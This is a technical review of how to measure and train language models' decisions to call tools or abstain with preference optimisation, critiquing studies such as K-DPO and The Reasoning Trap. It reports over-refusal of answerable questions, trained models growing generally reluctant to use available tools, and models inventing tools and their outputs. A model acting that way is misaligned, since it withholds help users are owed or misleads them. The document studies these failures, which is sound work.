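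Tracking refusals separately on known and unknown questions makes a jump in the total easier to interpret. If refusals rise only on unknown questions, the training is working. If they rise equally on both, the model has probably become more likely to say "I don't know" in general, and the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint or add pairs in which the refusal is the rejected response. A sudden fall also needs attention, since Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusals fell by more than half during training on pairs meant to increase them.

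## Testing a trained model for lost accuracy

If a model calls a tool less often after direct preference optimisation (DPO), it may have learned which questions it can answer unaided, or it may have become less likely to call the tool whatever the question. Overall accuracy does not reliably show which happened, because it also depends on how many of the test questions the model could already answer without the tool.

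Suppose a model correctly answers 95% of known questions and 10% of unknown ones from memory, and 90% of both kinds with a tool. Before training, model A calls the tool on 80% of both kinds. One training method turns model A into model B, which calls the tool on 30% of both kinds. Another turns model A into model C, which calls the tool on 20% of known questions and 80% of unknown ones.

| | Calls on known | Calls on unknown | Accuracy if 60% are known | Accuracy if 95% are known |
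|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 80% | 84.2% | 90.2% |
| Model B | 30% | 30% | 69.7% | 90.5% |
| Model C | 20% | 80% | 86.0% | 93.0% |

Model B correctly answers 93.5% of known questions (0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 95%) but only 34% of unknown ones (0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 10%). When 60% of the questions are known, it scores 14.5 points lower than A. On an easy benchmark where 95% are known, it scores slightly higher than A with fewer than half the calls, so a developer who tested only on that benchmark would think that making fewer calls had not reduced accuracy.

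### Telling a moved threshold from better discrimination

Let *H* be the share of unknown questions on which the model calls the tool, and *F* the share of known questions on which it does. Signal detection theory, a framework from research on perception, turns these into two numbers:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

The function *z* converts a proportion to the point on the standard normal curve with that proportion of the area to its left, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.8) is 0.84. The sensitivity *d′* measures how well the model tells the two kinds of question apart. The criterion *c* is its threshold for calling, and a positive value means it tends not to call. Model A has a *d′* of 0 and a *c* of −0.84, while B has a *d′* of 0 and a *c* of 0.52, so training only moved B's threshold. Model C has a *d′* of 1.68 and a *c* of 0.

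The formulas assume that the model's evidence for calling follows a normal curve of the same width for both kinds of question. They also fail if a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because *z* is then infinite. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), which applies the formulas to refusals of harmful requests, avoids this by adding 0.5 to the numerator of each rate and 1 to the denominator.

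Moving the threshold can greatly change accuracy even if discrimination stays the same. If model C kept its *d′* of 1.68 but *c* rose to 1, it would make a call for about 44% of unknown questions and 3% of known ones. With 60% known questions, its accuracy would fall from 86% to about 75%.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give a real example from When2Call, a benchmark of tool-calling decisions. Gemma-2-9b scored 0.65 and Phi-3.5-mini 0.64 for making the right decision, with equal weight given to questions that need the tool and questions that don't. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most questions, including many where it shouldn't have. Gemma-2-9b therefore needs to call the tool more often, and Phi-3.5-mini less often.

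They then moved the threshold deliberately, using a direction in each model's internal activations that made it more likely to say yes when asked whether it was wise to use a tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. They trained four models to imitate copies of themselves with this direction added. Sensitivity did not change significantly, but the models became more willing to act, including on six other benchmarks. Models that were initially reluctant became more accurate, by up to 6 points. Those that were initially too willing mostly got worse or stayed about the same, and one lost about 10 points.

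A gain in accuracy after DPO is weak evidence that a model has learned its knowledge boundary, because training may only have corrected a bad threshold. A developer can check this by adjusting the untrained model's threshold. When Dong and colleagues always pushed five models towards acting, accuracy fell in 12 of 25 tests. When they used fifty labelled examples per benchmark to choose the direction and strength of the push, accuracy fell in only one. If such an adjustment matches the gain from DPO, the model probably learned little about individual questions from the preference pairs.

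### Accuracy by prior knowledge and without tools

The most direct way to find lost accuracy is to group the test questions by how often the untrained model answers them correctly without tools, then compare accuracy and tool calls in each group before and after training. The groups have to stay the same, or questions the model has forgotten will move into the group it rarely answers correctly, where the loss is harder to see. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) groups tasks into those that models mostly solve without tools, those they sometimes solve, and those they almost never solve. It checks the grouping by running every task with the tools removed.

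The samples used to sort the questions should not also serve as the baseline score. Suppose the model has a true accuracy of 50% on each question in a set, and the developer calls a question simple if at least four of eight samples are right, and complex otherwise. The simple questions will average 61% on those eight samples, and the complex ones 31%. With a tool that makes no difference, the model would score about 50% on both groups, so the tool would seem to lower accuracy by 11 points on simple questions and raise it by 19 on complex ones.

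Zeng and colleagues appear to reuse samples in this way when they compare accuracy with and without a Python interpreter on simple and complex problems. The effect is probably small for the simple problems, since most models got nearly all of them right, but it may account for part of the interpreter's apparent benefit on complex ones. Reusing samples does not affect a comparison of two models that both use tools, as long as the groups are the same.

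In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) run each model on the same questions three times, once without the tool, once with a compulsory call, and once with the model free to choose. Doing this before and after DPO helps identify the cause of any lost accuracy. If accuracy falls without the tool, training has harmed the model's internal knowledge or its reasoning. If it falls only when the call is compulsory, the model has become worse at using the tool. If it falls only when the model can choose, the model has become worse at deciding when to call the tool.

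They also calculate the score a model would get if it always chose the better of its two results, one with the tool and one without. On a task that asked models to describe people and things from real chat logs, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 for factual accuracy without web search, 0.86 when it had to search and 0.85 when it chose for itself whether to search. Choosing the better result each time would have given 0.94. No model could reliably reach this upper limit, because some of the better results will have been better by luck.

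### Measuring the decision itself

A model can get nearly every answer right while making poor decisions about when to use tools. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks that needed no tool, such as translation and summarising. Qwen3-max completed 96% of these tasks correctly, but it completed at most about 19% of them correctly without calling a tool. However, Li and colleagues used a checklist of things language models cannot do to decide which tasks needed no tool, and did not test what each model could do.

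Two common measures summarise the decisions in one number. Balanced accuracy, which Guan and colleagues used to test DeepRAG's retrieval decisions, is the average of the shares of correct decisions on unknown and known questions. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely the model's calls match the questions that need them:

$$\text{Balanced accuracy} = \frac{H + (1 - F)}{2}$$

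$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

*TP* counts calls on unknown questions, and *FN* counts unknown questions answered without a call. *FP* counts calls on known questions, and *TN* counts known questions answered without a call. An MCC of 1 means every decision was right, and 0 means the calls are unrelated to whether the question is known.

Models A and B have a balanced accuracy of 0.5 and an MCC of 0 on any mix of questions, so both measures reveal the problem that was hidden on the easy benchmark. Model C has a balanced accuracy of 0.8 on either mix, but its MCC is 0.59 with 60% known questions and 0.31 with 95%, because only 17% of its calls in the 95% mix are on unknown questions. MCCs from different benchmarks are therefore hard to compare. Balanced accuracy does not depend on the mix, but it changes when the threshold moves. In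 the example where model C made fewer calls, its balanced accuracy would fall from 0.8 to 0.7, although its ability to tell known from unknown questions had not changed.

These measures treat every question the model doesn't know the answer to as one where it should call a tool, but a tool does not always help. When Wu and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-120B web search, 44% of its poor or middling descriptions improved and 32% of its good ones got worse. Developers can instead label each question by whether the tool raises accuracy on it. They also need to check the calls themselves, since a model can be right to call a tool and still send it a malformed request. *When Top-K Misses the Decision* (2026) tests this separately.

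For abstention, suppose the same model answers 1,000 questions without tools, of which 600 are known. Before training it answers them all and gets 610 right. After training it gives these responses:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 known questions | 513 | 27 | 60 |
| 400 unknown questions | 10 | 90 | 300 |

The usual measures are then:

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
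| Abstention precision | Unknown questions declined ÷ all declined | 300/360 = 83% |
| Abstention recall | Unknown questions declined ÷ all unknown | 300/400 = 75% |
| Over-refusal | Known questions declined ÷ all known | 60/600 = 10% |
| Coverage | Questions answered ÷ all questions | 640/1,000 = 64% |
| Accuracy when answering | Right answers ÷ questions answered | 523/640 = 82% |
| Overall accuracy | Right answers ÷ all questions | 523/1,000 = 52% |

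Accuracy when answering has risen from 61% to 82%, but the model now gives 87 fewer right answers as well as 273 fewer wrong ones. The change is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a third as much harm as a right answer does good. Zhao, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Curriculum Expert Iteration for Reliable LLM Reasoning*, report accuracy when answering, which they call precision, together with the refusal rate. Both are needed because a model could achieve high precision by answering only the easiest questions.

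The over-refusal formula understates the loss because it leaves out the unknown questions that the model would have answered correctly. The model would have been right on about 57 of the 60 known questions it declined, and also on about 30 of the 300 unknown ones. The developer can count these lost answers directly by asking the declined questions again and requiring an answer.

Studies also define recall differently. *Divide-Then-Align* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula above. Wen and colleagues also count wrong answers to known questions as missed chances to abstain, which would lower the result here from 75% to 70%.

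Some responses don't fit either category. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) reports that after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), 31% of one image-and-text model's responses combined a refusal with other content. A grader that checks only for a refusal phrase would count these as clean abstentions.

### Controls

The model should answer the same questions before and after training, with the same prompt, sampling settings, software and hardware. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites a study in which Llama-3-8B answered far fewer questions when given an explicit instruction about saying "I don't know". *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that one model's score on a mathematics competition varied by up to 8 points between computers.

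A random reduction in calls shows how much accuracy the model would lose if it dropped calls without regard to what it knows. If *s*₀ is the score without the tool, *s*₁ the score with compulsory calls and *r* the share of questions on which the model calls, random calling would give

$$s_{\text{random}} = s_0 + r\,(s_1 - s_0)$$

When 60% of the questions are known, model C calls the tool on 44% of all questions. Random calling at that rate would give 73.8% accuracy, so C's better choices add 12.2 points. Model B calls the tool on 30% of questions and scores 69.7%, exactly what random calling at that rate would give. Applied to Wu and colleagues' results, the formula gives 0.66 for GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 0.72 when it chose for itself. For GPT-5.5 the formula gives 0.85, which matches its actual score, so its choices about when to search were no better than random on that task.

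A simple baseline for abstention is to decline questions at random, which leaves accuracy on the remaining questions unchanged on average. A stronger baseline applies a confidence cut-off to the model from before the training, set so that it answers as many questions as the trained model. Retraining may not work as a way to match the number of questions answered. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes models trained by reinforcement learning with different rewards for abstaining. They answered nearly everything when abstaining scored −1, the same as a wrong answer. At −0.9, the share of questions they answered dropped abruptly, and raising the reward further made little difference.

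An SFT baseline, trained only on the chosen responses from the same pairs, shows whether the rejected responses added anything. It should start from the same model and get a similar amount of training. If it does as well as the DPO model, the developer could have used SFT, which is simpler.

Testing a model in a domain absent from its training shows whether it learned something general about its knowledge or only which topics to look up. Dong and colleagues also trained their four models on correct labels for the questions about physical tools. Accuracy on new questions of the same kind rose by 17 to 24 points, and sensitivity rose too. On other benchmarks, sensitivity rose in some cases and fell in others, and it changed about as much in models trained on shuffled labels. Shuffled labels would also be a useful control for DPO, because if a model trained on them makes just as few tool calls,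 the reduction did not come from learning what it knows.

### How uncertain a score on 30 problems is

After DPO, the accuracy of Zeng and colleagues' Qwen3-8B rose from 86.1% to 89.6% on GSM8K but fell from 43.3% to 33.3% on AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems. Training may have made the model worse at hard problems, or the drop could be noise.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats test questions as a random sample from a larger set of possible questions. With one answer per question, the standard error has the same formula as for repeated samples of one question, except that *p* is now the score and *k* is the number of questions. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For a score of 50% on 30 problems, the standard error is 9.1 points, so the interval runs from about 32% to 68%. The normal approximation is rough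 with so few problems.

Zeng and colleagues averaged eight attempts per problem, which reduces the noise from sampling but not from having only 30 problems. If the model's accuracy on individual problems is spread evenly between 0 and 100%, eight attempts bring the standard error down to 5.9 points, and unlimited attempts would bring it only to 5.3. Treating the 240 answers as independent would understate it at 3.2 points. Zhou (2026, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*) found that this mistake made intervals about half as wide as they should be for new problems on a programming benchmark.

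Comparing the two models problem by problem removes some of the noise, because both tend to find the same problems hard. If their scores on individual problems have a correlation ρ, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

With a standard error of 5.9 points for each model, the 10-point fall has these intervals:

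| Correlation between the models' scores | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|
| 0 | −26 to +6 points |
| 0.5 | −22 to +2 points |
| 0.8 | −17 to −3 points |

The fall is therefore statistically significant only if the two models' scores are closely correlated, which can't be determined from the averages alone. Larger tests are more likely to detect a small loss. Suppose training turns 6.5% of a model's answers from right to wrong and 3.5% from wrong to right, a net loss of 3 percentage points. With one answer per question, a developer would need about 860 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting this loss.

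These intervals apply to one pair of trained models, and training again with a different random seed might give a different result. For this reason, *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) reports variation between training runs separately. In the comparison of 20 DPO variants, plain DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.27 points across five runs, so a 2-point loss could easily go unnoticed in a single run.

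To show that a model kept its accuracy, the developer has to decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable, say 1 point, and then show that the whole confidence interval for the change in accuracy lies above −1 point. Finding no significant loss is not enough, because a small test will miss most losses. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses limits fixed in advance and also compares two sets of samples from the same model. Any difference between those sets is noise, so if the method reports it as a real change, it will also report false losses after training.

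## Training models to make fewer tool calls

Zeng and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether preference pairs can reduce tool overuse. Their method, knowledge-aware DPO (K-DPO), trains a model to prefer solutions with few tool calls over those with many. They report that it cut calls by 82.8% and raised accuracy. Other researchers have used DPO to stop models calling tools that don't exist. Accuracy rose in one of those experiments, but in another the model became much less useful.

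### Calls on problems the model can already solve

Before training anything, Zeng and colleagues measured how 16 models used a Python interpreter on the GSM8K test problems. Each model first tried every problem eight times without the interpreter. Problems it got right at least half the time counted as easy for that model, and the rest as hard. Each model then tried the problems again with the interpreter available and decided whether to call it.

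| Models | Calls per easy problem | Calls per hard problem | Accuracy on easy problems without the interpreter | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six reached through an API, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 93.2% | 86.4% |
| Four trained by reinforcement learning (RL) to use tools | 1.42 | 1.57 | 93.2% | 89.9% |
| Six general open-weight models | 0.86 | 0.93 | 95.8% | 81.3% |

All three groups made almost as many calls on easy problems as on hard ones. The accuracy losses are less reliable. Two Llama models account for most of the loss in the last row, and the four Qwen models in that group lost only 2.5 points on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 was recorded as failing 959 of the 1,319 school problems more than half the time, so a formatting or grading fault probably affected its scores.

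For a finer measurement, they sampled 1,024 unaided answers to each of 1,379 problems from the GSM8K test set and the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, which have 30 problems each. The number of calls stayed roughly level as a model's unaided accuracy on a problem rose. The interpreter helped Qwen3-8B and ReTool-32B, one of the RL-trained models, most on problems they solved unaided 20–40% of the time. In a separate test, they offered models only tools that were irrelevant to the question. The leading models correctly made no call 80.2% of the time on average, and the open-weight models 62.5%.

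Other groups have found the same mismatch with other tools. Wu and colleagues report that a model's own assessment of whether it needed help did not consistently predict its calls to web search or a calculator. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* reports that Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Prompts that discouraged calls reduced them on easy tasks, but also on hard tasks where the model needed them.

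Asking models to decide explicitly whether they need a tool doesn't solve the problem either. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026), models stated whether they needed a tool before doing the task. Their answers were a poor match for their actual need, and having to answer first substantially changed which tools they then called.

Zeng and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to clutter in the context, but a model may also stop reasoning once it has an output to rely on. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka studied 1,679 competition-level problems for which code is helpful but not enough. Even when models ran the right code correctly, they used its output in place of an argument. Their solutions looked correct but lacked a coherent justification, which a test that checks only the final answer would miss.

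### The K-DPO experiment

To build the preference pairs, Zeng and colleagues ran 1,024 trials on the problems in the GSM8K training set. They paired solutions to the same problem that made very few tool calls, such as zero or one, with solutions that made many, and marked the former as preferred. They give no cut-off for which problems produce pairs, so it is unclear how the measurement of internal knowledge shaped the data.

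Training took about six hours for one pass over the data, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, β = 0.05 and batches of 256. The last evaluated checkpoint was at step 60, so the run probably used at least 15,000 pairs. Because β was small and the run was short, most pairs probably kept close to their full weight throughout.

Each cell below gives accuracy with the interpreter available, then the average number of calls per problem.

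| | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | ReTool-32B before | ReTool-32B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.1%, 2.2 | 89.6%, 1.6 | 87.3%, 2.5 | 94.2%, 0.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 43.3%, 1.9 | 33.3%, 1.4 | 50.0%, 3.1 | 53.3%, 1.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 26.7%, 1.2 | 33.3%, 1.5 | 36.7%, 3.1 | 43.3%, 2.5 |

ReTool-32B became more accurate on all three benchmarks while making fewer tool calls. Qwen3-8B lost ten points on AIME 2024, and on AIME 2025 it gained nearly seven points but made more calls. Zeng and colleagues' statement that the method improves accuracy and reduces calls across the three benchmarks is therefore true only of ReTool-32B.

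The AIME changes are very uncertain. The paper describes its scores as averages over eight answers per problem, but all twelve scores in this table correspond to whole numbers of problems. On AIME 2024, for example, Qwen3-8B's scores correspond to 13 of 30 problems before training and 10 after. Averages over eight answers would rarely all match whole numbers, so each score may come from a single answer per problem. If so, and if the results before and after training were independent, the 95% interval for the ten-point fall would run from about −34 to +14 points, wider than the interval calculated earlier for eight answers. Across both competitions, Qwen3-8B solved 21 of 60 problems before training and 20 after, and ReTool-32B solved 26 before and 29 after.

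### Where the 82.8% comes from

The 82.8% reduction in tool calls after K-DPO applies only to ReTool-32B. The paper reports a drop of 2.56 calls per problem, which implies a fall from about 3.09 to 0.53. For Qwen3-8B, the drop was 0.52 calls, or 22.7%.

Zeng and colleagues appear to have calculated both figures on the mixed set of 1,379 problems, of which 96% come from GSM8K, so the headline result mostly reflects school mathematics. In the results table, ReTool-32B's calls fell by 80% on GSM8K, 61% on AIME 2024 and 19% on AIME 2025. The average reduction is 78% when weighted by the number of problems and 52% when the three tests are weighted equally.

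The starting figure is also hard to reconcile with the results table, where ReTool-32B makes 2.5 calls on GSM8K before training. The earlier measurements do include a value of 3.09, the model's average on easy GSM8K problems. By either figure, ReTool-32B used the interpreter unusually often. None of the other 15 models averaged more than 1.5 calls on easy GSM8K problems, so few of them could have cut as many calls.

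The stated accuracy gains, about 3% for ReTool-32B and 1% for Qwen3-8B, do not match the results table either. Weighting the three tests equally gives a gain of 5.6 points for ReTool-32B and none for Qwen3-8B. Weighting every problem equally gives gains of about 6.8 and 3.3 points.

### Comparison with an untargeted cut

On GSM8K, both models score higher without the interpreter than with it, even after K-DPO. Combining Zeng and colleagues' results for easy and hard problems gives an unaided accuracy of 96.1% for Qwen3-8B and 94.9% for ReTool-32B. A model that does worse when it calls a tool will improve if it makes fewer calls, whether or not it has learned which ones to drop.

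We can roughly estimate the effect of an untargeted cut by assuming that the harm from the interpreter is proportional to the number of calls. Qwen3-8B lost 10.0 points at 2.2 calls per problem, so at 1.6 calls it should lose about 7.3 points and score 88.9%.

| GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | ReTool-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, no interpreter | 96.1% | 94.9% |
| Before training, with interpreter | 86.1% | 87.3% |
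| Expected after an untargeted cut of the same size | 88.9% | 93.4% |
| After K-DPO, with interpreter | 89.6% | 94.2% |

K-DPO beat the untargeted cut by only 0.8 points for each model, about one standard error, so the GSM8K gains are weak evidence that either model learned the limits of its knowledge. The comparison is also uncertain because the paper's tables disagree about Qwen3-8B's GSM8K accuracy with the interpreter before training. The earlier measurements put it at 94.6%, not 86.1%. If the higher figure is right, K-DPO made the model less accurate.

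The competition problems give better evidence for ReTool-32B. Without the interpreter it solved only about 18% of them, so it needed help on most. After K-DPO it made 40% fewer calls on these problems but solved three more, which suggests that it dropped calls that added little and kept useful ones. Sixty problems are too few to establish a gain in accuracy, but a model that had stopped using the interpreter would probably have solved far fewer.

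Qwen3-8B shows no such pattern. Before training, it made more calls on school problems than on competition problems, even though the competition problems are harder. After training, it made about 1.5 calls on all three tests.

### What K-DPO did not test

In every preference pair, the preferred response makes fewer tool calls. Unlike DeepRAG's pairs, these pairs therefore do nothing to correct Qwen3-8B's tendency to make no tool calls on problems it can rarely solve without them.

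The training problems also gave the models little reason to learn which problems need a tool. Without tools, Qwen3-8B solves 97% of the problems in the GSM8K test set at least half the time, and ReTool-32B solves 96%. If the training set is similar, a model can fit almost all the preference pairs by making fewer tool calls on every problem. This could look like good judgement when most of the test questions are easy too, as in the earlier benchmark example.

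The models may also have learned to prefer short solutions, since solutions with more calls are usually longer. Zeng and colleagues report no baseline trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the chosen solutions, and no control with shuffled labels.

The only tool was a Python interpreter, which Zeng and colleagues list as a limitation. An interpreter carries out steps the model could often do itself, whereas a search engine can supply facts missing from its weights. A model that has learned to rely on its own arithmetic may not have learned when to rely on its memory of a date. The experiment did not measure calibration after training, so it cannot show whether the models' confidence became more accurate. It also did not measure accuracy without the interpreter, so it cannot show whether training damaged their internal knowledge.

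### Nemotron 3 Nano and tools that do not exist

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a smaller DPO experiment on a model with 31.6 billion parameters, about 3.2 billion of them active for each token. NVIDIA wanted to stop the model from calling tools, such as Python or web search, when none were listed in the system message, the instructions that come before the user's question. It counted any such call as a hallucination.

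The training data came from 1,000 mathematics problems and 1,000 multiple-choice questions in science and technical subjects. The model wrote 32 solutions to each, and NVIDIA turned them into about 50,000 preference samples under three conditions:

| Condition | What decides the preference |
|---|---|
| No tools available | Whether the final answer is correct |
| Tools available | Whether the final answer is correct |
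| No tools available, with a penalty | Any attempt to call a tool counts against a solution |

When tools are available, a correct solution counts as equally good with or without a needless call, so these pairs do not discourage tool overuse in Zeng and colleagues' sense. The model can still learn from them that calling a tool is worthwhile when it leads to the right answer, which may have protected useful calls.

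Training lasted only 50 steps with batches of 128, so the model saw about 6,400 samples. That may be why NVIDIA found that a dataset of 10,000 samples worked about as well as the full 50,000. The loss combined DPO with an SFT term (weight 0.2) and a penalty for drifting from the starting model (weight 0.05).

| Test without tools | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Invented calls before | Invented calls after |
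|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 80.88% | 84.58% | 1.25% | 0% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science questions | 65.15% | 69.19% | 8.33% | 0.7% |

The fall in invented calls on GPQA is unlikely to be due to chance. The gains in accuracy are less certain. The GPQA scores are consistent with a gain of eight correct answers, from 129 to 137 out of 198, which is the number of questions in a widely used subset of the test. On AIME 2025, the model solved the equivalent of about one more problem out of 30.

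Removing invented calls could explain the whole GPQA gain if a little over half of the affected answers became correct. It can explain only part of the AIME gain at most, because accuracy rose by 3.7 points and only 1.25% of the AIME samples had contained an invented call. The rest of the AIME gain may have come from the pairs that rewarded correct answers, or from chance.

NVIDIA tested the model only without tools, so the results do not show whether it became more reluctant to call a useful tool when one was available. NVIDIA left this DPO stage out of the released model's training because RL had already reduced invented calls to a similar level.

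### The Reasoning Trap

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) applied DPO to a model that invented tools almost every time. They had produced this model by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RL on SynTool, a set of artificial tasks that require several tools. The training rewarded only the final result, and the model had to write out its reasoning before each call.

The evaluation of invented calls used two requests for each of 296 tools. The first request named a tool, such as a restaurant address finder, when the model had no tools. The second needed a certain tool when the model had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. Reviewers removed requests that a model could answer from its own knowledge. DeepSeek-R1 judged the responses and marked one as a hallucination if the model used or invented a tool, or answered as if it had the information.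 The correct response was to admit that the tool was missing.

RL raised the model's average reward on SynTool from 0.22 to 0.45 but also made hallucinations far more common. Reasoning seems to have caused much of the increase. When Yin and colleagues repeated the training without the reasoning step, the hallucination rate with no tool rose from 34.8% to only 41.4%, compared with 90.2% with reasoning. Reward rose only to 0.28. RL on GSM8K, which involves no tools, also increased hallucinations.

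They then tried to reverse the damage with two kinds of preference pairs. When the necessary tool was missing, the chosen response said the tool was missing and the rejected response invented the tool and its output. When the tool was available, the chosen response called it correctly and the rejected response refused to help. They also tried telling the model not to use tools it had not been given.

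| | Hallucinations with no tool | Hallucinations with an irrelevant tool | Reward on SynTool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| After RL | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| After RL, with the instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| After RL and DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

DPO reversed a little over 60% of the rise in hallucinations and about half of the gain in reward. The resulting model still hallucinated more than the original but was better at tasks that needed tools.

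DPO can be compared with a simple baseline that sends a random 52% of requests to the RL model and the rest to the original. This mixture would also have an average reward of 0.34, with hallucination rates of about 64% and 78%. DPO's rates were 7 to 8 points lower, a modest advantage that may not hold up, since each test had only 296 requests.

The reward may have fallen because the model refused to use available tools, made fewer calls within a task, or chose worse arguments for its calls. Yin and colleagues do not separate these causes. They also do not report the number of preference pairs, the proportion that favoured refusing, the β or the learning rate. If most pairs favoured refusing, a general reluctance to act would be unsurprising.

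They conclude that there is a fundamental trade-off between reliability and capability, and *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) repeats this, calling it a trade-off with no known resolution. One DPO run on one 7-billion-parameter model cannot establish a fundamental trade-off, but it does show that training on preference pairs in both directions does not guarantee that a model will stay useful.

### Teaching the model to ask or decline

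*Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes Relign, a method that teaches a model to ask the user for missing information or request a different set of tools instead of making a bad call. The model first learns these two actions by SFT. It then samples its own responses at each step of a task, and GPT-4o sorts them into correct calls, bad calls and the new actions. The DPO pairs rank correct calls above both new actions, and both new actions above bad calls.

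The researchers tested Relign on 958 tasks, 610 of which were impossible because the necessary tools or details were missing. The table gives the overall results for Llama-3.1-8B. A task counts as a reliable success if the model completed it without a bad call affecting the result.

| | Reliable successes | Bad calls | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 65.3% | 50.8% | 2.2 |
| SFT alone | 69.6% | 23.4% | 1.7 |
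| DPO alone | 66.3% | 46.1% | 2.3 |
| SFT, then DPO | 77.2% | 14.6% | 1.5 |

DPO achieved little on its own, probably because the model seldom asked for help before SFT taught it to. After SFT, DPO raised reliable successes by 7.6 points and removed more than a third of the remaining bad calls. SFT and DPO together also improved success on the solvable tasks alone, so the model did not gain only by declining impossible ones. The model also improved on a different benchmark, where calls to the right function rose from 87.8% to 89.5% in one typical setting. GPT-4o labelled the training pairs and judged bad calls in the main test, so the results may partly reflect agreement with GPT-4o.

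In *DiaTool-DPO*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025) used pairs of whole dialogues to teach a model when to call a tool, ask for missing details or decline. Each of the 16,794 pairs contained a suitable and an unsuitable dialogue for the same request. Because a refusal takes one turn and a tool dialogue takes several, they adjusted the DPO loss so that the number of turns would not distort the comparison. They also required the model to favour the suitable dialogue by a margin.

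They also included the SFT control that is missing from the K-DPO experiment. The percentages below are for Llama-3-8B on a Korean benchmark.

| | Correct calls | Asks for missing details | Declines when no tool fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial SFT | 84.3% | 63.9% | 82.6% |
| More SFT, on the chosen dialogues | 45.7% | 80.6% | 91.3% |
| DPO without the adjustments | 85.7% | 80.6% | 87.0% |
| DPO with the adjustments | 85.7% | 91.7% | 91.3% |

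Imitating the chosen dialogues taught the model to ask and decline but nearly halved its correct tool calls. DPO improved asking and declining while keeping the correct calls, even without the adjustments to the loss. The rejected dialogues probably explain this difference, because many of them showed the model asking or declining when it should have made a call.

The scores are consistent with a test set of about 70 calls, 36 requests with missing details and 23 requests that no tool could serve. Jung and colleagues ran each experiment only once. The drop in correct calls after further SFT is large enough to take seriously, but a difference of one or two refusals is too small.

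DPO did not always improve refusals. On one of the company's own 8-billion-parameter models, the share of correct refusals fell from 91.3% to 82.6%, a drop of about two requests. Only 7% of the preference pairs favoured refusing, while nearly a third had a refusal as the rejected response. Jung and colleagues suggest that having so few pairs in favour of refusing made the model forget some of what it had learned in SFT, although Llama improved with the same mix of pairs.

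### Why the results differ

K-DPO, Nemotron 3 Nano and *The Reasoning Trap* all aimed to reduce tool calls, but the models had to learn different things, and the researchers measured usefulness on different tasks.

| | K-DPO | Nemotron 3 Nano | *The Reasoning Trap* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to discourage | Extra calls to a working interpreter | Any call when no tools are listed | Calls when the necessary tool is missing |
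| Pairs that can favour a call | None | Those where a call led to the right answer | Those where the right tool is available |
| Behaviour before DPO | About 1 to 3 calls per problem | 1–8% of answers with an invented call | 90–100% hallucinations |
| Test of usefulness | Mostly school problems the models can solve unaided | Mathematics and science without tools | Tasks that require tools |
| Result | Up in five of six tests | Up in both tests | Reward down by about a quarter |

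How useful the tools were in each test probably explains much of the difference. On GSM8K the interpreter lowered accuracy, and in NVIDIA's tests there was nothing to call, so a model that became reluctant to use tools would lose little in either case. On SynTool the same reluctance would lead to fewer correct answers. To compare the results properly, researchers would have to test K-DPO and NVIDIA's model on tasks that can't be done without a tool.

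The decisions also differ in difficulty. Nemotron 3 Nano could avoid every invented call by checking whether the system message listed any tools. Yin and colleagues' model had to recognise that a request needed a tool it didn't have, even when another tool was available. In K-DPO, the prompt alone doesn't determine whether the model should call a tool, because that depends on whether the model can solve the problem unaided. A model may therefore learn to stop inventing tools without getting better at judging what it knows.

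The starting models also matter. NVIDIA made a small correction to a model that already behaved well, and added terms to the loss to limit the change. Yin and colleagues tried to undo a habit that RL had strongly rewarded. A larger change in behaviour is more likely to affect a model's other abilities, although Yin and colleagues did not test this by varying the starting model.

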